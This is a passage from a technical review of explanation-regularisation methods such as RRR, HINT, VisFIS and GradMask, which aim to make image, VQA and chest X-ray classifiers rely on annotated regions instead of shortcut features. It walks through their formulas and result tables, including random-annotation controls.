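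The size of all these gains depends on how the researchers chose the strength λ. According to the main text, they kept the value with the highest accuracy on the shifted test set and reported accuracy on that same set, though an appendix describes tuning on the validation set instead. Picking the best of five results favours every objective over the uncorrected network, which has no λ to tune. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five medians will be about 0.6 points too high on average, even for an objective that does nothing. Averaging over many settings doesn't remove this bias. It could account for a fair part of a 1.6-point gain, but much less of a 4.8-point one.

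Someone correcting a real model would also rarely have such a test set. At a correlation of 95 per cent, 5,000 ordinary validation images contain about 250 in which the shortcut points to the wrong class, compared with 4,500 in the shifted set. Delzer and Bender warn that tuning with many such images makes a correction method look more robust than it will be in practice, so they kept the strong correlation in their own validation data.

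### Reliance on the item and on the shortcut

To measure reliance, Dembinsky and colleagues gave the trained networks two kinds of altered image. One kept only the item, on a plain background. The other kept only the shortcut, which now always matched the class. They called the difference in accuracy the foreground preference:

$$
\Phi = A_{\text{item only}} - A_{\text{shortcut only}} .
$$

Suppose an uncorrected network classifies 40 per cent of items correctly when shown only the item, and 90 per cent when shown only the patch. Its foreground preference is the difference, −50 points. If training changes these accuracies to 70 and 60 per cent, the preference rises to +10. It also rises to +10 if they change to 40 and 30 per cent, but the network is still no better at recognising clothes. Readers therefore need both accuracies as well as the difference.

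With patches, the uncorrected ResNet18 scored higher on the shortcut alone than on the item alone at every correlation, including 50 per cent, where the patch was wrong half the time. With backgrounds and colour casts, it mostly scored higher on the item alone at 50 per cent and shifted towards the shortcut as the correlation grew.

Sufficiency again had the most consistent effect. It raised accuracy on the item and made the shortcut less dominant for patches and strongly correlated backgrounds. Invariance and Alignment raised the preference in some settings, but their effects were smaller and less consistent. Uncertainty sometimes lowered accuracy on the shortcut, but it often lowered accuracy on the item too.

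Part of Sufficiency's advantage on the item-only test images comes from training on thousands of similar images, which also show the item on a plain average background. The other networks may do badly on the test images partly because such images are unfamiliar. Uncertainty has a similar advantage on the shortcut-only images, where it trained the network to give uncertain predictions. The shifted test set contains only normal-looking images, so Sufficiency's gains there are better evidence that it changed which features the network uses.

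### Agreement with the mask

The ranking changed when Dembinsky and colleagues measured plausibility, mainly with Importance Mass, the share of total absolute attribution that lies on the item. Invariance and Alignment raised it by up to 14 points on average. Sufficiency raised it less, and Uncertainty did not raise it consistently.

Training was almost bound to produce this result. When the attribution method is the input gradient, Importance Mass is 1 minus the Invariance loss, except that training uses the gradient for the correct class and the test uses the gradient for the predicted class. A rise on that map shows that the reduction in loss carried over to new images, but it does not independently confirm that the network now uses the item.

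Among the other five attribution methods, results from SmoothGrad and integrated gradients improved in much the same pattern as those from the input gradient. Results improved by a smaller amount, and less consistently, for the three methods that hide parts of the image: LIME, occlusion (which covers one square at a time) and SHAP (which estimates each segment's contribution from many combinations of visible and hidden segments). If Invariance and Alignment had shifted the networks' decisions onto the item as strongly as they shifted the gradients, the results from these three methods should have improved more clearly.

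The choice of λ can't explain the weak link between map and behaviour. When Dembinsky and colleagues chose λ for the most plausible maps instead of the best shifted accuracy, plausibility improved more consistently, and Invariance and Alignment still led. Gains on one outcome did not reliably bring gains on the others.

*Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) found a similar split in much larger medical images. A loss that pulled Grad-CAM maps towards annotated regions substantially improved their agreement with those regions in all four networks tested. Classification changed little, with two summary scores rising for three of the networks and falling slightly for the fourth. The maps changed considerably even when the extra loss had a low weight.

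### Fidelity

Dembinsky and colleagues measured fidelity by altering pixels in two orders, from the highest attribution to the lowest and the reverse. If a map is faithful, the prediction should change early in the first order and late in the second. Let $u_k$ be 1 if the network still makes its original prediction after step *k* of the first order, and 0 if it does not, and let $v_k$ be the same for the second order. With *n* steps, the score is

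$$
\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\,(v_k-u_k), \qquad w_k=\Bigl(1-\tfrac{k-1}{n}\Bigr)^{3}.
$$

The cube gives the early steps the most weight. For maps of single pixels, each step alters 5 per cent of the image, so there are 20 steps, and the first five carry 67 per cent of the weight.

No objective reliably raised the fidelity score. Invariance and Alignment improved it for some gradient-based maps, but Sufficiency often lowered it on ResNet18, even where it had improved behaviour most. When the background correlation was 95 per cent, Sufficiency raised both shifted accuracy and foreground preference, but fidelity fell for all six attribution methods.

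The combined objective gave an even odder result for patches at 95 per cent. Fidelity dropped, even though shifted accuracy and accuracy on the item rose, accuracy on the shortcut fell, and the maps moved onto the item. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training changed the maps more than it changed the networks' behaviour. The uncorrected network's maps could score highly on fidelity because they correctly highlighted the patch it was using.

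The formula suggests another explanation. A network that depends on a large item can score lower on this measure than one that depends on a small shortcut, even if the map describes both equally well. Suppose a network depends on a patch so small that the first step removes it, and the map ranks that patch first. The prediction changes immediately in one order and only at the end in the other, so the score is about 5.5. If a second network depends on a large item and the map is just as accurate, but the prediction doesn't change until more than a quarter of the image is removed, the score is about 1.8.

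Other fidelity measures also give conflicting results. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise three types of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI slices. They added a loss that rewarded Grad-CAM maps for staying consistent when the image was flipped or cropped, without using tumour masks. The share of attribution inside the tumour rose from 11.17 to 18.01 per cent.

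One fidelity score, which restores pixels in order of attribution, improved from 0.73 to 0.78. Another, which deletes them, worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and a third stayed at 0.57. These differences are no larger than the variation between the five parts of the data, and each network had only one random seed. The study also had no shifted test set, so its results cannot show whether reliance on other parts of the scan changed. That matters for these data because Akter and colleagues cite earlier work that predicted the tumour type from parts of the images outside the tumour.

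### Colour casts and other shortcuts spread over the whole image

Sufficiency lost most of its lead when the shortcut was a colour cast. Its gains were weaker and less regular, and Invariance and Alignment became more competitive. This happened because the mask removes only what lies outside the item, which eliminates a corner patch but leaves a tinted shirt tinted. The tint still predicts the label, so Sufficiency gives the network a second set of images in which the shortcut works.

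Invariance and Alignment do not solve the problem either. They discourage the network from using the tint in the surroundings, which may help a little, but it can use the same tint on the item. Its attribution map would then correctly lie entirely on the item, and removing the surroundings would not change the prediction. The network would pass every check based on the mask while classifying clothes by their tint, and only changing the tint would reveal this.

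Older experiments had already shown that explanation penalties struggle with colour. In 2019, Rieger and colleagues gave each digit in MNIST its own colour and inverted the colours in the test images. The uncorrected network scored 0.2 per cent, far below chance, because the colours were now associated with the wrong digits. With RRR it also scored 0.2 per cent, although RRR reached 99.0 per cent on their version of Decoy-MNIST. Rieger and colleagues raised accuracy to 31.0 per cent by penalising the contributions of single pixels in isolation. A single pixel can show colour but not shape, so this penalised the shortcut without requiring a mask to mark its location.

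Squaring gradients is a particular weakness when a shortcut covers many pixels. Suppose that a logit rises by *k* when every pixel in a region of *N* pixels gets brighter by one unit, and that each pixel contributes equally. Each gradient is then *k*/*N*, and the squared gradients add up to

$$
N\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^2=\frac{k^2}{N}.
$$

A penalty on squared gradients is 64 times smaller for a shortcut spread over 1,024 pixels than for one confined to 16 pixels with the same effect on the logit. Invariance uses absolute gradients, which add up to *k* in both cases.

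Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, compared RRR on spread-out and local shortcuts. They brightened hand X-rays of one age group, hid a message in the lowest bits of the pixel values of some skin images, and printed a timestamp on photographs of one ImageNet class. The fourth shortcut occurred naturally in a collection of celebrity portraits, where people with visible collars seldom have blonde hair. The table gives accuracy on images with the shortcut, before and after correction with RRR.

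| Shortcut | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness (whole image) | 49.8 → 49.8% | 46.3 → 47.9% | 44.3 → 49.6% |
| Hidden message (whole image) | 34.9 → 42.8% | 56.8 → 61.1% | 62.9 → 68.7% |
| Timestamp (local) | 43.5 → 49.6% | 52.9 → 59.1% | 53.2 → 59.1% |
| Collar (local) | 82.8 → 91.2% | 58.3 → 74.7% | 58.3 → 75.6% |

Dreyer and colleagues conclude that RRR works well only for local shortcuts. The contrast between brightness and collars supports this, but RRR gained about as much on the hidden message as on the timestamp. The mask covered every pixel for both whole-image shortcuts, brightness and the hidden message, so RRR could not penalize the shortcut separately from the hand or the lesion and acted as a general penalty on gradients. Some of its gain on the hidden message may come from smoothing, since a network that responds less to tiny changes in pixel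 values should also respond less to a message hidden in them.

Their own method also penalises a gradient, but inside the network. They estimated the direction in which the shortcut moves the activations of a late layer, using only a label for whether each image contains the shortcut, and penalised the squared slope of the output along that direction. This slope adds up the units' small contributions before they are squared, so spreading the shortcut over many units does not shrink the penalty in the same way. Accuracy on the brightened X-rays rose to 77.7 per cent for VGG-16, close to its 78.8 per cent on normal ones. For ResNet-18 it rose to 74.2 per cent, but accuracy on normal X-rays fell from 75.1 to 71.1 per cent.

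In a later paper, *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues used RRR only for artefacts with a clear location, such as rulers and plasters. They used methods based on internal directions for all artefacts, including slight shifts in colour or brightness. They also note that an artefact can overlap the evidence a doctor needs, so masking the artefact removes that evidence too.

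### How the penalties differed from RRR

Invariance and Alignment produced small gains, whereas RRR recovered all the accuracy lost to the grey squares in Friedrich and colleagues' experiment on Decoy-FMNIST. Dembinsky and colleagues used harder images, with photographs behind the clothes, but their penalties also differed in ways that probably matter.

Friedrich and colleagues' masks marked the square, so RRR acted only on the shortcut. Invariance spreads its penalty over everything outside the item, most of which is harmless background. It also scales the map, so the network can still respond to the patch as strongly as before if its response to the item grows. Finally, Invariance uses the gradient for one class, whereas RRR sums over all classes. If that gradient is taken from a single logit, a term shared by all the logits could distort Invariance's map.

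The penalties may also have been too weak. The Invariance loss was usually between 1% and 100% of the label loss, and λ never exceeded 1. Ross and colleagues had advised making the two terms similar in size. Dembinsky and colleagues consider their range of λ wide enough because small values already changed the maps and the effect then levelled off. But the network's behaviour can still change after a map stops improving, so this does not rule out larger gains from a stronger penalty.

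Sufficiency and Invariance also differ both in what they require of the network and in whether they act on images or attributions, so the comparison doesn't isolate either difference. Ying and colleagues had tried a version of Invariance that acts on images, training the network to give the same answer whichever irrelevant features were visible, but they preferred the attribution version after tuning. Including both versions in the clothing experiment would have shown the effect of using attributions more directly.

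These images give Sufficiency an advantage because their masks follow the items almost exactly. On a skin photograph, a mask drawn slightly too small would cut off the border of the lesion, and Sufficiency would then train the network to make a diagnosis without that border. Dembinsky and colleagues propose testing natural shortcuts next, especially in medical images.

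## Random and wrong annotations that work as well as correct ones

In the clothing experiment, the attribution constraints raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points, and even a larger gain would not have shown that the masks were responsible. An explanation penalty also competes with the label loss and can smooth the whole network, whatever the masks mark. A control with random masks can separate these effects. Suppose that researchers train one network with correct masks, one with random masks and one with no penalty, and measure each network's accuracy *A* on a shifted test set. Then

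$$
A_{\text{correct}}-A_{\text{none}} = (A_{\text{correct}}-A_{\text{random}}) + (A_{\text{random}}-A_{\text{none}}).
$$

The accuracy gain from an explanation penalty can be split into the gain from having correct masks and the gain from applying the penalty with masks that carry no information. If the penalty works by directing the model to the right evidence, the second part should be zero or negative. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested random masks on two methods that had improved accuracy by 8 to 10 points. Almost all of the improvement came from the second part.

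### Answering questions about pictures

In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives a photograph and a question, such as "What colour are the bananas?", and chooses an answer from a long list. The model can often answer "yellow" correctly without using the photograph. The shortcut feature is the wording of the question, whereas the annotations mark parts of the image.

The VQA-CPv2 test rearranges a standard dataset, VQAv2, so that the answers to each type of question have different frequencies in training and testing. For example, "tennis" might be the most common answer to "What sport" questions in training and "volleyball" the most common in testing. A model that has learned the training frequencies will do badly on the test.

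Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, tried to make models rely more on the image. They used data from an earlier study in which people saw a question and a blurred photograph, and sharpened parts of the photograph until they could answer. This gave attention maps for 40,554 question-image pairs, about 6 per cent of the dataset. Their network, UpDn, divides each photograph into regions that mostly contain objects. They gave each region a human importance score based on how much attention people paid to it compared with the rest of the image.

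The HINT loss compares this human ranking with the network's own. The network's sensitivity to region *r*, written $\alpha_r$, is the sum of the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to that region's features. The loss is

$$
L_{\text{HINT}}=\sum_{(r',r)\ \text{misranked}}\left|\alpha_{r'}-\alpha_r\right| ,
$$

where a pair is misranked if people and the network put its two regions in opposite orders. If people rank a baseball bat above a tree, and the network's sensitivities are 0.2 for the bat and 0.5 for the tree, the pair adds 0.3 to the loss. Once the bat's sensitivity exceeds the tree's, the pair adds nothing.

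SCR (Self-Critical Reasoning), which Wu and Mooney published in the same year, only divides regions into influential and non-influential. It penalises the network if the correct answer is more sensitive to a non-influential region than to an influential one. It also penalises the network if the region that matters most for the correct answer matters even more for a wrong answer.

HINT raised UpDn's accuracy on the test by about 7 points, to 46.7 per cent. Selvaraju and colleagues attributed this to better visual grounding, meaning that the network based its answers on the relevant parts of the image. They had also tried matching the network's attention weights to the human maps, but this did not reduce its dependence on the question. They reasoned that later layers may not use the regions a network attends to, whereas gradients link each region directly to the answer.

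### Human, inverted and random scores

Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned a trained UpDn network with HINT and SCR on the annotated examples, using four versions of the importance scores. The first two were the human scores and their inverse (1 minus the human score), which favours the regions that people ignored. The other two were random numbers between 0 and 1, either fixed throughout training or redrawn every epoch. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

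| Training | VQA-CPv2, training data | VQA-CPv2, test data | VQAv2, validation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| HINT, human scores | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| HINT, inverted scores | 71.2% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| HINT, fixed random scores | 72.0% | 48.1% | 59.5% |
| HINT, redrawn random scores | 71.9% | 48.1% | 59.4% |
| SCR, human scores | 75.9% | 49.1% | 61.3% |
| SCR, inverted scores | 75.7% | 49.2% | 59.1% |
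| SCR, fixed random scores | 70.0% | 49.1% | 61.4% |
| SCR, redrawn random scores | 69.6% | 49.2% | 61.5% |

HINT gained 8.1 points on the test data with human scores and 8.0 with random scores, so correct annotations contributed 0.1 points. Redrawing the random scores in every epoch also made no difference, so the gain did not require pushing the network towards the same regions each time.

To check whether the small differences were significant, Shrestha and colleagues divided test questions into 5,000 random subsets and compared the subset accuracies using Welch's t-test. Every version differed significantly from the baseline, but no p-value between versions of the same method was below 0.3. Any true difference between those versions is probably tiny compared with the 8-point gain, though the test does not prove that they are equally accurate.

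They also counted how often two networks were both right or both wrong on the same question. HINT with human scores agreed with the other HINT versions on 90 to 92 per cent of questions, and with the baseline on 84 per cent. The researchers concluded that the versions do not work in fundamentally different ways. But the inverted and random versions agreed with one another more often, on 94 to 97 per cent of questions, so the human scores may have changed some answers without increasing the number of correct ones.

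### The source of the gain

All the versions lost 8 to 14 points of accuracy on the VQA-CPv2 training data. They also lost accuracy on the VQAv2 validation data, where the answer frequencies had not changed. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that the extra loss terms interfere with fitting the training data, so the network partly forgets which answers were common, which helps accuracy when the frequencies change but hurts it when they stay the same.

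Results by question type fit this explanation. HINT with human scores raised accuracy on yes/no questions from 41.1 to 65.2 per cent. "No" is the more common answer in the training data and "yes" in the test data, so a network can gain a lot on these questions by answering "no" less often, without making better use of the image. Accuracy rose only from 12.0 to 13.8 per cent on counting questions, which do require using the image, and from 47.2 to 47.5 per cent on all other questions.

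The averages may hide a small benefit from the annotations. On "other" questions, SCR reached 48.0 per cent with human scores and 45.1 per cent with random scores. On yes/no questions, however, it did worse with human scores, at 70.3 per cent compared with 74.7 per cent. HINT also lost one to two points less on VQAv2 with human scores than with the alternatives. Shrestha and colleagues did not report significance tests for these differences.

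If interfering with training is enough to improve results, a penalty with no annotations should work too. The researchers tested this by training the network to give every possible answer a score of zero, alongside the usual label loss. This penalty uses neither masks nor gradients. When they applied it to a fixed 1 per cent of the training data, the network scored 48.9 per cent on the test, more than with HINT and almost as much as with SCR.

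It is less clear why this penalty changes the network's answers. Suppose an answer is correct for a share *q* of a group of questions that the network cannot tell apart. The label loss alone is lowest when the network gives that answer a score of *q*. Adding the zero-score penalty with weight λ moves the best score to *q*/(1 + λ). Every score shrinks by the same factor, so the highest-scoring answer stays the same, and a network that fully minimised the combined loss would make the same mistakes as before. The gain must therefore arise during fine-tuning, before the network reaches that minimum, and Shrestha and colleagues reported results after only eight epochs.

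### Poor maps and better accuracy

Shrestha and colleagues also measured how often correct answers were improperly grounded, meaning that the region with the highest sensitivity was not among the three that people had found most relevant. With human scores, 70.24 per cent of HINT's correct answers and 80.22 per cent of SCR's were improperly grounded. Both figures were lower than with inverted or random scores, so the annotations did have some effect on the maps. The most sensitive region was in the top three for about 30 per cent of HINT's correct answers, compared with 8 per cent for a randomly chosen region if an image has 36 regions, a number that Ying and colleagues used in similar experiments.

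The rank correlation between the network's sensitivities and the human scores followed a similar pattern, at 0.01 for the baseline, 0.10 for HINT with human scores and 0.05 to 0.06 for HINT with random ones. Both measures use gradients, so they could miss a region that the network uses if the gradient there is small.

HINT's failure differs from that of a model whose attribution maps improve while it still relies on the shortcut. With HINT, accuracy on the shifted test set improved a great deal, but the maps remained poor and the improvement had little to do with the annotations. A shifted test set can reveal that a model with clean maps still uses a shortcut, but it cannot show why HINT's accuracy rose, whereas the control with random annotations can.

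### Smaller gradients as an explanation

In a review of papers on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Quintin first guessed that random annotations help because they make a network depend on fewer parts of its input. In a later edit, the best guess is instead that they shrink the gradients of the network's output with respect to its input and so make its behaviour smoother.

The formula for HINT gives this idea some support. When the scores are random and redrawn every epoch, each pair of regions is misranked half the time, so the average loss is

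$$
\tfrac12\sum_{r<r'}\left|\alpha_{r'}-\alpha_r\right| .
$$

The loss then penalizes any difference in sensitivity between regions. Halving every sensitivity halves this loss, as it does when the scores are human or inverted. Shrinking the gradients therefore reduces the loss in every version.

The explanation is incomplete because HINT's gradients are taken with respect to the image, so smoothing them does not directly limit the influence of the question, and because the zero-score penalty achieves the same gain without using gradients. The two penalties could still be related. Shrestha and colleagues define sensitivity as the gradient of an answer's probability *p*, which contains the factor *p*(1 − *p*) when each answer is scored separately. Lowering *p* from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts this factor from 0.25 to 0.09. Training with HINT may therefore lower the score of the correct answer, much as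 the zero-score penalty does. Measuring gradients and scores during fine-tuning would help test this, as would a penalty on the total gradient with no ranking.

### Objectives that need correct annotations

Ying and colleagues developed VisFIS partly in response to this result. It combines Sufficiency, Uncertainty, Invariance and Alignment, and Dembinsky and colleagues later tried the same combination on clothing images. Ying and colleagues tested it on CLEVR-XAI, which has computer-generated scenes with exact masks; GQA, which has natural photographs; and VQA-HAT, which uses the maps from the blurred-photograph study. For each dataset, they made a shifted test set by changing how often different answers occurred. The table gives UpDn's accuracy on these shifted test sets.

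| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.80% | 31.80% | 28.76% |
| Random regions hidden, no annotations | 39.08% | 31.65% | 29.34% |
| HINT | 37.96% | 31.99% | 27.38% |
| SCR | 37.31% | 31.61% | 28.26% |
| VisFIS, correct annotations | 43.78% | 34.88% | 31.21% |
| VisFIS, random annotations | 33.28% | 29.93% | 27.51% |

HINT and SCR gained little or nothing here. VisFIS gained 2.5 to 7.0 points with correct annotations and lost accuracy with random ones. It also raised accuracy on the ordinary test sets by 1.2 to 3.0 points, so its gains did not come from forgetting the training frequencies. With LXMERT, a stronger pretrained network, the gain on the shifted CLEVR-XAI test was only 1.1 points.

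Part of the drop with random annotations comes from the harm that wrong annotations do. With random marks, Sufficiency often hides the object that the question is about, so the network has to guess from the question alone. It is fairer to compare VisFIS with the network trained with random regions hidden, where those regions changed throughout training. VisFIS beat that network by 4.7 points on CLEVR-XAI.

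In an appendix, Ying and colleagues show which objectives need correct annotations by randomising the annotations for one objective at a time and keeping them correct for the other three.

| Objective with random annotations | Accuracy on the shifted CLEVR-XAI test |
|---|---|
| None | 43.78% |
| Sufficiency | 36.70% |
| Alignment | 39.58% |
| Uncertainty | 41.87% |
| Invariance | 44.20% |

Randomising the annotations for Sufficiency removed the entire gain, while randomising them for Invariance did no harm. Invariance is the objective closest to RRR, and its contribution to VisFIS may have come from something other than the masks. However, the other objectives still used correct annotations, which could have made up for the wrong ones. Invariance alone raised accuracy by 2.1 points with correct masks, but the paper does not report the same test with random masks. Alignment, the other objective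 that acts on attributions, did depend on correct annotations.

### Whether better explanations predict better accuracy

Ying and colleagues also asked whether measures of a network's explanations could predict its accuracy on shifted data. Across their UpDn networks on CLEVR-XAI, the correlation between average plausibility and shifted accuracy was only 0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19. Ordinary test accuracy predicted shifted accuracy far better, with a correlation of 0.863 on networks not used to fit the prediction. Adding plausibility and fidelity barely changed the correlation, to 0.861. Adding measures of how the network behaved when relevant or irrelevant regions were hidden lowered it slightly, to 0.852.

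This result depends on the group of networks compared. In Shrestha and colleagues' experiments, the networks that did best on the shifted test did worse on ordinary data, so choosing by accuracy on ordinary data would have picked the baseline.

For single predictions, plausibility was more informative, but only when fidelity was high. Using about four million predictions, Ying and colleagues estimated that when the map had high fidelity, the answer was right about 90 per cent of the time if the map matched the human annotation as closely as possible, and about 12.5 per cent of the time if the match was as poor as possible. When fidelity was low, plausibility had almost no relationship with accuracy. The researchers caution that these correlations need not be causal. For example, a difficult question could lead to both a wrong answer and an odd map.

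Plausibility can also rise without any human annotation. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) compares ways of training attention maps for text classifiers. A general constraint on the maps made them more plausible, as did training on words that people had highlighted. Both methods preserved classification performance, although too strong a constraint quickly reduced it.

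### Tests that do not require the picture

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, argue that tests such as VQA-CPv2 are a poor way to judge grounding. If a test required a model to use the relevant part of the image, the model would almost never answer correctly with bad grounding. On VQA-CPv2, UpDn answered 36 per cent of questions correctly with bad grounding and only 14 per cent correctly with good grounding. Three other shifted tests, two of them by Ying and colleagues, had the same problem.

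This weakens the case both for and against HINT. A network whose grounding had improved might gain little on such a test, because it could already answer many of the questions without grounding. The random control shows that HINT's gain was not evidence of grounding, but it cannot show that annotations are useless.

Reich and Schultz built a stricter test by changing the relevant object and keeping the question. If the answer was "cat", they edited the cat's description in the network's input to describe a dog or a bird, and changed the correct answer to match. These edits were easy because the network received words for each object's name, attributes and location instead of pixels. UpDn's accuracy was 40.1 per cent on the original questions and 16.3 per cent on the altered ones. It answered only 3.7 per cent of the altered questions correctly with bad grounding. Reich and Schultz did not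 test HINT or SCR this way, so we don't know whether human scores would beat random ones on a test that requires the image.

### The same control on other tasks

Random annotations have given mixed results outside VQA. In *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (2024), Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues trained networks to detect computer-generated faces, fake irises and abnormal chest X-rays. An extra loss trained each network to make its class activation maps, which show where its last convolutional layer responds, resemble saliency maps from people. The table gives the AUC of one network, DenseNet-121, averaged over ten runs, where 0.5 is chance.

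| Map used in training | Faces | Irises | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.528 | 0.881 | 0.734 |
| Random noise | 0.559 | 0.889 | 0.699 |
| Inverted human map | 0.460 | 0.823 | 0.444 |
| Blob in the centre | 0.754 | 0.848 | 0.726 |
| Human map | 0.714 | 0.929 | 0.762 |

Human maps beat random noise on all three tasks, including with the two other networks tested. Most of the benefit on irises and X-rays therefore seems to come from the content of the maps. On faces, the share due to the penalty alone varied widely between networks. Random noise produced about a sixth of the human maps' gain for DenseNet and four-fifths for Inception. Boyd and colleagues write that inverted maps were worse than no maps on every task, but in their figures for faces, inverted maps beat no maps for two of the three networks.

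The central blob did better than human maps on faces for all three networks. Boyd and colleagues explain that they had aligned and cropped the faces, so a blob in the centre covered much the same features people had marked. General knowledge of where faces sit in the images was enough, without annotations for each image.

Real annotations had a clear advantage in a robotics experiment by Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026). *GazeAct* recorded where people looked while they operated a robot, then trained the robot's control network to direct its attention to the same places. Across six tasks with 100 trials each, the success rate was 59.5 per cent without the added attention loss and 73.5 per cent with real gaze. It fell to 49.5 per cent when the target spread attention evenly over the image and to 55.5 per cent when the target favoured the centre. Replacing recorded gaze with a separate model's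 predictions gave 67.2 per cent, which kept more than half of the gain.

The loss helped only when its weight was low. At ten times that weight, real gaze gave 58.0 per cent, slightly below the network trained without the loss. A general benefit from the penalty is therefore an unlikely explanation. But evenly spread and central targets also differ from real gaze in shape, and a closer control would use real gaze from a different moment or scene.

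*From Attribution to Action* (2025) also compares sources of masks for training image classifiers. Training with masks from fixed methods, such as a general segmentation model, worked better than training without an explanation loss, and masks learned for the task worked better still. This suggests that mask quality matters, but the comparison did not include random masks, so it does not show how much of the gain would remain with uninformative ones.

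Swapping masks between images is a convenient control because it preserves the masks' size and shape, but it fails when the relevant feature is always in the same place. On Boyd and colleagues' aligned faces, a swapped map would still mark the eyes and mouth. In a dataset where every patch is in the upper left corner, a swapped mask would still cover the patch. The control then also has to move the masks within the image.

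## Chest X-rays from a changed mix of hospitals and views

A planted square has a known position, so a mask can cover it exactly. In hospital data, the shortcut may be the look of a whole X-ray, which varies with the equipment and the direction of the beam. In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019, final version 2021), Viviano, Simpson and colleagues tested whether networks whose saliency maps agree better with a mask are also more accurate when a shortcut stops predicting the label. Closer agreement with the mask went with higher accuracy for a planted shortcut, but not for X-rays.

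### Two X-ray tasks with a reversed correlation

One task was to recognise an enlarged heart in X-rays from two collections, PadChest and the NIH's ChestX-ray8. Among patients with the condition, 90 per cent came from PadChest in the 5,542 training images and 90 per cent came from the NIH in the validation and test images. Each set had equal numbers of sick and healthy patients and equal numbers from each collection, so the healthy patients followed the opposite pattern. A network that predicted the condition only from the hospital would be right on 90 per cent of the training images and 10 per cent of the test images.

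The other task was to recognise pneumonia, and the shortcut was the view, meaning whether the beam passed through the chest from front to back or from back to front. In training, 90 per cent of the pneumonia images had one view, and at test 90 per cent had the other. The researchers also built versions of both datasets in which disease had no correlation with hospital or view.

For hearts, the mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, because networks in earlier work had relied on the shoulder. For pneumonia, it consisted of boxes around the affected areas. Viviano and colleagues compared standard training of a ResNet-18 with RRR and four other methods:

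- **GradMask** penalises the gradient, outside the mask, of the difference between the two classes' logits.
- **ActDiff** runs each image through the network twice, once unaltered and once with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. It penalises the distance between the two sets of activations in a late layer.
- **Adversarial training** uses the same pairs. A second network learns to tell their activations apart, and the classifier learns to make this impossible.
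- **Masked training** uses only the shuffled copies, but the test images are whole.

If *E* is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside, $\tilde x$ is the shuffled copy and *h* gives the late-layer activations, the two added losses are

$$
L_{\text{GradMask}}=\left\|(1-E)\odot\frac{\partial |z_1-z_0|}{\partial x}\right\|_2, \qquad L_{\text{ActDiff}}=\left\|h(\tilde x)-h(x)\right\|_2 .
$$

GradMask is closely related to RRR but doesn't share its blind spot for images on which the classes are equally likely. *GradMask* (Simpson, Dutil and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method for medical datasets with only 64 or 128 training images. The method raised test AUC by 0.007 to 0.027 on three tasks and lowered it by 0.028 on a fourth.

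On the shifted test sets, a network that ranked patients only by hospital or view would have an AUC of about 0.1, where 0.5 is chance. To score the maps, Viviano and colleagues selected the pixels with the highest attribution, taking as many as the mask contains. They then computed the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both the selection and the mask divided by the number in either. If a share *q* of the selected pixels is inside the mask, IoU is *q*/(2 − *q*), so an IoU of 0.10 means that 18 per cent of them are inside, and 0.17 means 29 per cent. Large masks are easier to hit by chance, so IoU is not comparable between the two tasks.

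### Crosses and boxes

Viviano and colleagues began with a task in which the network had to tell artificial images with one cross from those with two. In training, every image with one cross also had a box in one bottom corner, and every image with two crosses had a box in the other. The boxes switched corners in the test images, and the standard network, which had learned to use the boxes, scored an AUC of 0.

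ActDiff and adversarial training solved the task, and their gradients moved away from the box. GradMask and RRR also moved the gradients and stopped the network from depending on the box, but their training was unstable and they never reached the best accuracy. Across all runs, those with higher overlap with the crosses tended to have higher AUC. Masked training was a partial exception because it solved the task even though its average map did not move away from the box.

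### Results on the X-rays

The table gives averages over ten runs on the shifted test sets, with IoU computed from input gradients.

| Training | Hospital shift, AUC | Hospital shift, IoU | View shift, AUC | View shift, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.70 ± 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.20 ± 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77 ± 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.56 ± 0.16 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 ± 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 0.08 |
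| Adversarial | 0.68 ± 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.62 ± 0.10 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 ± 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.49 ± 0.06 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 ± 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.21 ± 0.04 | 0.11 |

When the mix of hospitals changed, ActDiff and GradMask improved both the maps and the accuracy, but masked training had the highest AUC without better overlap. When the mix of views changed, GradMask had the best overlap but an AUC no better than chance, while ActDiff had the highest AUC but slightly worse overlap than standard training.

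GradMask's better overlap on the view shift also depended on the attribution method. The improvement was clear only with the input gradient, which GradMask trains on. With integrated gradients, GradMask's IoU was 0.08 compared with 0.05 for the standard network, and with occlusion both scored 0.08. On the hospital shift, GradMask improved overlap with all three methods.

GradMask's AUC of 0.49 can still reflect a large fall in reliance on the view. To estimate the fall, we can assume that a network's score adds its evidence from the lungs to a fixed bonus for the view that went with pneumonia in training. We can also assume that the lung evidence follows a bell curve in each class and would by itself give an AUC of 0.76, which the standard network reached when view and disease were uncorrelated. An AUC of 0.20 then implies a bonus of about 3.1 standard deviations of the lung evidence, while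 GradMask's 0.49 implies 1.3 and ActDiff's 0.68 implies 0.4. Under these assumptions, GradMask more than halved the network's use of the view, but the remaining bonus was enough to cancel the lung evidence.

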